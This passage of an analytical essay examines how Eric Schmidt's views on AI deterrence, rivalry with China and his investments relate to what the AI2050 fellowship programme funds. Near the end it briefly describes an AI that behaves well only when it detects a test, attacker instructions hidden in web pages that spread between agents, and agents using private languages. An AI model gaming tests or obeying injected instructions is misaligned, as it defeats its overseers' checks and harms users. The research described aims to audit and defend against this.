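His views on nuclear weapons have stayed close to the commission's. Patricia Jaworek of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, summarised a conversation he had there, probably in about 2024. She reports that he wanted people to keep the final decision on nuclear launches and drone use, and worried that faster warfare would leave them too little time to decide. He said that "we do not have a theory of deterrence going forward". He proposed starting with a "no-surprise" treaty, under which countries would not test powerful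 systems in secret, because a rival might detect the test and react. MAIM looks like an attempt to supply such a theory of deterrence.

Since 2021 Schmidt has come to believe that no country should try to seize superintelligence alone. He still wants the United States to lead in chips, research and AI weapons, and still distrusts promises from China that nobody can check.

### How this compares with problem 8

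Schmidt agrees with a good deal of problem 8 on the AI2050 list. Manyika asks for better cybersecurity for AI systems and ways to govern misuse, and the nonproliferation part of "Superintelligence Strategy" covers both. Schmidt has also proposed an international panel of experts for the governance of the most capable systems. MAIM also answers Manyika's call for "stably governing the emergence of AGI", though in an unusually threatening way.

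The commission's position is compatible with Problem 8, which calls for "governance of autonomous weapons" and does not mention a ban. The commissioners wanted human authorisation, careful testing and common standards among allies. They also suggested that the United States might share safety features with Russia and China to keep weapons out of unauthorised hands. But under these measures, each military would mostly govern itself, and the commissioners doubted that Russia or China had procedures as strict as America's.

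Schmidt's views and the AI2050 priorities match most closely on "verifiable AI treaties". The commission refused to sign a treaty that nobody could verify and asked the government to work on verification, which is roughly the research Manyika wants. Schmidt and his co-authors later added inspections of data centres and ways to check where chips are.

The conflict is over Manyika's example of avoiding race conditions "at the expense of safety". Schmidt and Work told Americans to "embrace the AI competition" because it would speed up innovation. The commissioners warned that competition could push countries to field untested weapons, but their main remedy for falling behind China was to go faster. When one country says it must win and proposes hundreds of billions of dollars in spending, the other has good reason to do the same, and each can cite the other's plans as proof that it must not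 slow down. China had announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, so Schmidt did not start the competition, but he helped persuade Washington to treat it as one the United States had to win.

His defenders can answer that only a country with a secure lead can be careful without falling behind. A laboratory two years ahead could test a dangerous system for six months and still be ahead, and a government with that lead could negotiate from a strong position. The argument is reasonable, but it holds only if the leader uses some of its lead for safety, and a six-month lead would leave much less time for that. Schmidt has not said when the United States should use its lead this way, and as of March 2026 he was not proposing a slowdown.

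Schmidt recommends both an American lead in AI and stable deterrence, which are different routes to restraint. MAIM works only while each side can still stop the other, so a very large American lead would undermine it and give China the strongest reason to attack. The two are compatible if the United States aims for a modest lead and leaves its most advanced projects open to inspection and sabotage. That would be much closer to what Manyika asks for than the commission's advice was, but it would require the United States to stay vulnerable on purpose, which few American politicians are likely to support.

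### Schmidt's financial interests

Critics also argue that Schmidt profits from the policies he recommends. CNBC reported in October 2022 that he and entities connected to him made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the NSCAI. The public could not see his financial disclosures. Walter Shaub, a former director of the US Office of Government Ethics, told CNBC that this was a conflict of interest. CNBC found no sign that Schmidt had broken any rules, and his spokesperson said he had complied with all of them.

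Congress wanted commissioners who understood the industry, and the others included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. They brought expertise, but several of their employers sold cloud computing to the government or hoped to, so the commissioners' agreement is weaker evidence for their spending proposals than it would otherwise be.

Schmidt's military interests have grown since then. In October 2024 he advised the US Army to give away its old tanks and buy drones. His own drone company, Swift Beat, agreed in July 2025 to make hundreds of thousands of drones for Ukraine. He may have started the company because he believed in drones, and the war in Ukraine has given him good evidence for that belief, but he would still gain if the Pentagon took his advice.

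His financial interests do not explain everything he recommends. Tighter controls on chips and inspections of data centres would burden the AI industry, in which he is heavily invested. MAIM is an even odder proposal for an investor with a large stake in Anthropic to make, because it would leave the most advanced American AI projects exposed to foreign attack.

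## How far Schmidt's views explain what AI2050 funds

Schmidt's ideas clearly helped create AI2050. It is harder to show that they determine which researchers it funds, because most of the work it supports would also make sense under a founder with different opinions.

### Who shaped the list

The best evidence for Schmidt's influence comes from the launch in February 2022, when Schmidt Futures announced that AI2050 "stems in part from issues raised in" *The Age of AI*, his first book with Kissinger. Schmidt's own statement began, "AI will cause us to rethink what it means to be human", close to the wording of problem 10. Manyika's examples under that problem include "human exceptionalism", also a concern of the book. Wendy Schmidt hoped to invest in people "who, like us, are both optimistic and cautious about AI", so the founders wanted fellows who shared their general outlook.

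Manyika's influence was probably at least as large. He compiled the list and edited an issue of the journal *Daedalus* on AI and society, which the launch statement also credits. Schmidt Futures invited the issue's contributors and people who had worked on the list to join the programme's first expert group. Seven of the first 17 senior fellows had written for the issue: Erik Brynjolfsson, Yejin Choi, Fei-Fei Li, Tobias Rees, Daniela Rus, Stuart Russell and John Tasioulas.

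Some of the list's wording resembles their work. Problem 3 gives "provably beneficial systems" as an example, a phrase that Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had used for years. Problem 10 includes the phrase "humanistic ethics", and Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, called his essay for the issue "Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics". The rest of problem 10 draws on Keynes and the idea of a world without economic worry, which is very different from Schmidt's book.

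However, Schmidt also wrote an essay for the *Daedalus* issue, about great-power competition and national security. Much of problem 8 covers the same subject. Manyika was already an established adviser to Schmidt Futures, so the two men had had plenty of time to influence each other. Where they agree, outsiders cannot tell whose idea an item was.

The dates are more helpful. Schmidt Futures promised that the list would be "updated often", but at the end of August 2026 the current version was still the one from June 2023. The original list apparently covered the same ten subjects in the same order. Manyika may have added "catastrophic risks" and "verifiable AI treaties" in 2023 or included them from the start, but either way they came before Schmidt's December 2024 remarks about unplugging AI and his March 2025 proposal of MAIM. Many AI researchers and executives were already warning of catastrophe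 by mid-2023, so Manyika would not have needed Schmidt to suggest the subject.

Schmidt's views since mid-2023, then, can have affected AI2050 only through the choice of fellows. Schmidt Sciences gives awards for work on "one or multiple items" from the list, and almost any serious AI project would qualify. A co-chair could therefore steer the programme without changing the list.

### The fellows since 2022

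AI2050 has named 127 fellows in five cohorts.

| Cohort | Senior | Early career | Total | Announced funding | Average per fellow per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 | 15 | 20 | Up to $4 million, early career only | Unknown |
| 2023 | 7 | 19 | 26 | Up to $12.5 million | $240,000 |
| 2024 | 5 | 20 | 25 | Up to $12 million | $240,000 |
| 2025 | 7 | 21 | 28 | More than $18 million | $214,000 |
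| 2026 | 6 | 22 | 28 | Up to $16 million | $190,000 |

Each average is the announced sum divided by the number of fellows and the length of the awards in years. Awards went from two years to three in 2025. Cohorts are slightly larger than in 2024, but fellows now receive about a fifth less per year on average.

The mix of fields has changed more than the list has. Schmidt Sciences' roll of fellows includes about nine philosophers, artists or other humanities scholars among the first 46, but only one among the next 53, the philosopher Raphaël Millière, though the 2026 cohort includes David Danks. If *The Age of AI* had continued to guide the awards, there should have been more such fellows, because its questions about knowledge and human identity are philosophical. The change does match Schmidt's move towards talking about AI agents and scientific discovery. But ChatGPT's release in late 2022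 drew the field towards language models, so independent reviewers might well have made the same choices.

Dan Hendrycks, Schmidt's co-author on "Superintelligence Strategy", is an early career fellow from the 2023 cohort. This is the closest personal link between the programme and Schmidt's political views. Schmidt Sciences announced the cohort in March 2024, a year before the paper came out, so the fellowship was not a reward for writing it. Schmidt may have already admired Hendrycks's work, or the programme may have introduced them.

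Two other fellows took positions before Schmidt publicly adopted similar ones. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University and another 2023 fellow, argues that countries gain more from spreading a technology through their economies than from inventing it first. Schmidt and Selina Xu made a related argument about AI in August 2025, although Ding has been more doubtful that China is good at spreading technology. Brynjolfsson, a senior fellow since 2022, directs the Stanford laboratory that organised the 2026 open letter on AI and the economy, which Schmidt signed. The fellows could have influenced Schmidt as well as the reverse, though none of this proves that he got his ideas from them.

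None of the 99 fellows named up to 2025 is listed at an institution in mainland China or Latin America, although the launch statement named Latin America as a region fellows would come from. The lack of fellows in China limits what the programme can do for the international cooperation that problem 8 calls for. It could reflect Schmidt's view of China as a rival, but a closed nomination process that relies on people the organisers already know would explain both gaps.

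### What the 2026 fellows are working on

The 2026 cohort is the best test of Schmidt's recent views because Schmidt Sciences named it on 1 October, well after he published them. The table sorts 11 of the 28 projects by hard problem. Juan Carlos Perdomo's project is classified by the programme's own label, "Responsibility". The other ten are listed under the problem whose examples they match best, based on descriptions from Kohlhaas, Moore and Halpern, the University of Toronto's *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to address data scarcity in drug discovery*, and ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

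| Problem | Fellows and their subjects | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1: limits of current AI | Bernhard Schölkopf (cause and effect), Alex Damian (training AI models) | 2 |
| 4: humanity's greatest challenges | Akari Asai (agents for scientists), Chris Maddison (drug discovery), Sendhil Mullainathan (scientific theories) | 3 |
| 2 and 3: reliability, safety and control | Francis Bach (auditing), Andrea Bajcsy (robots), Sahar Abdelnabi and Daniel Fried (trust between agents), Maksym Andriushchenko (measuring capabilities and risks) | 5 |
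| 7: responsible use | Juan Carlos Perdomo (distributing scarce help) | 1 |
| 8: misuse and rivalry | None | 0 |

Capabilities and science account for five projects (45%), as do problems 2 and 3. The sample is small and mostly from computer science. The other 17 fellows include Danks and Florian Tramèr, who studies attacks on AI systems, so the shares for the whole cohort could be quite different.

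Bach, a senior fellow at the French research institute Inria, wants to build a system that audits an AI from the outside. People would write explicit safety limits, and the auditor would check the AI's behaviour against them in normal use and in controlled tests. It would assess whether the evidence supports an action, or whether the AI should get more information or leave the decision to someone else. This would be useful for an agent that plans laboratory experiments, where a confident mistake could be expensive or dangerous. But the auditor would depend on people writing the right limits and thinking of the right tests, and an AI that behaved well whenever it detected a test could still pass.

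Abdelnabi and Fried both study teams of AI agents. Abdelnabi is concerned that agents trust each other too much. An agent that reads instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page may pass them on to other agents, which treat the message as coming from a colleague. She plans several layers of defence, including limits built into the system's design and rules about what each agent may do. Fried is working on ways for agents to check that others have kept their commitments, and he wants people to be able to follow those checks.

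Fried's project is the closest match to Schmidt's fear of agents that share a private language. Schmidt Sciences' *News and Updates* also includes a September 2026 article on the subject, "AI agents evolve their own languages", which a Schmidt Sciences employee wrote with two academics. Even so, the match is weak evidence that Schmidt chose the project. Manyika had listed "multi-agent systems" under both problem 1 and problem 3 by June 2023. In 2024 the programme made Michael Wooldridge, who has studied such systems for decades, a senior fellow. By 2026 companies were widely using teams of agents, so any funder of AI safety would have had reason to support this work.

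Maddison's project is about a shortage of data in drug discovery. A laboratory may have many cheap, rough measurements of how molecules behave but only a few expensive ones that show whether a drug is likely to work. Maddison wants AI to learn from both kinds, so that the rough data make up for some of the missing good data. Drug discovery lacks the quick checks that Schmidt's most confident forecasts rely on, so the project addresses a weakness in those forecasts.

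Mullainathan, an economist and computer scientist at MIT, is studying how to turn patterns that AI detects into theories that people can test. *The Age of AI* uses halicin to illustrate a very similar problem. If Mullainathan succeeds, scientists would get an explanation along with the answer. Schölkopf is trying to build AI that learns about cause and effect by acting and experimenting, which might help with the limit on discovery that Schmidt described to Tangen. Here too the list is enough to explain the funding, because problem 1 includes causal reasoning and "novel scientific conjectures/theories".

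None of the 11 projects is mainly about problem 8, which is more surprising because Schmidt has spent so much of his public life on competition with China. Abdelnabi's could partly count, because Manyika includes the security of AI systems under that problem, but none of the projects deals with treaties, autonomous weapons or rivalry between countries. The most likely reason is that Schmidt pays for that work elsewhere. In the launch statement, Schmidt Futures mentioned two examples, SCSP and a programme at Yale on AI and national power that the Schmidts had set up two months earlier. The lack of such work among the 11 projects also suggests that he did not intend AI2050 to promote an American lead.

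### Whether optimism crowds out risk

Schmidt's remarks in AI2050's announcements grew more optimistic until 2025, then became more cautious in 2026. At the launch he warned of "unintended consequences" and recalled that nobody had expected social media to disrupt elections. Later in 2022 he asked people to "pay attention to both its potential benefits and risks", according to Schmidt Futures. By December 2024 he thought the benefits "can far outweigh the challenges", as Schmidt Sciences reported. His 2025 statement began "AI is underhyped" (Princeton University, *Tri Dao and Ellen Zhong named AI2050 Fellows by Schmidt Sciences*, 2025). In 2026 he praised researchers who "confront risks before they become crises", according to the University of Toronto.

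The awards did not follow these changes in tone. The 2024 senior fellows included Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto, who is looking for ways to put an upper limit on how often a model will do something rare and harmful. Ordinary testing can miss behaviour that occurs once in a million uses, but a system with many millions of users would still produce it regularly. In 2025, the year of the "underhyped" statement, the new fellows included Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI. The American Bazaar reported that the cohort's aims included safer models, AI scientists and medical research. About half the sorted projects in 2026 are about safety or reliability. The changes in tone appeared in statements written for press releases, which are a poor guide to anyone's beliefs.

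Schmidt's worries about AI have had a more direct effect on a separate programme. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) links the programme's goals to an article he wrote for the *Wall Street Journal* about the need for safety protocols. No AI2050 announcement since the fellowships' launch connects their funding so clearly to something he published. The safety programme's first 27 projects received about $370,000 each on average and mainly aimed to develop better tests for large language models, so that the models would cause less harm, make fewer errors and be harder to misuse. This work is closer to problem 2 than to Schmidt's fear of a system that improves itself and cannot be stopped.

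Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety supplied computing power, and OpenAI gave the researchers access to its models. Schmidt's philanthropy was willing to fund people who publicly disagreed with him, at least when they were eminent. One recipient, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, is among the best-known critics of exaggerated claims about AI, while Schmidt thinks most people underestimate it. Another, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

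The safety programme has grown since then. By June 2026, Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* listed about 58 people under "Science of Trustworthy AI", which is probably the same programme under a new name, since Bengio and Narayanan are among them. The programme's current budget is unclear. Bajcsy and Andriushchenko were on that list before they became AI2050 fellows. Schmidt Sciences has continued to fund safety through both programmes, though it could have left safety to the new one and used AI2050 for science and capabilities.

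Schmidt's optimism is easier to see in the size of his other gifts. The $148 million that he and Wendy Schmidt added for postdoctoral researchers using AI in science is almost 15 times the safety programme's opening budget. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the safety programme has since made more awards and AI2050 also pays for safety work. Supporting hundreds of young scientists also costs more than funding a few dozen projects on testing. Still, the Schmidts have put far more money into using AI for science than into the safety programme, as one would expect given Eric Schmidt's view that AI's benefits "can far outweigh the challenges".
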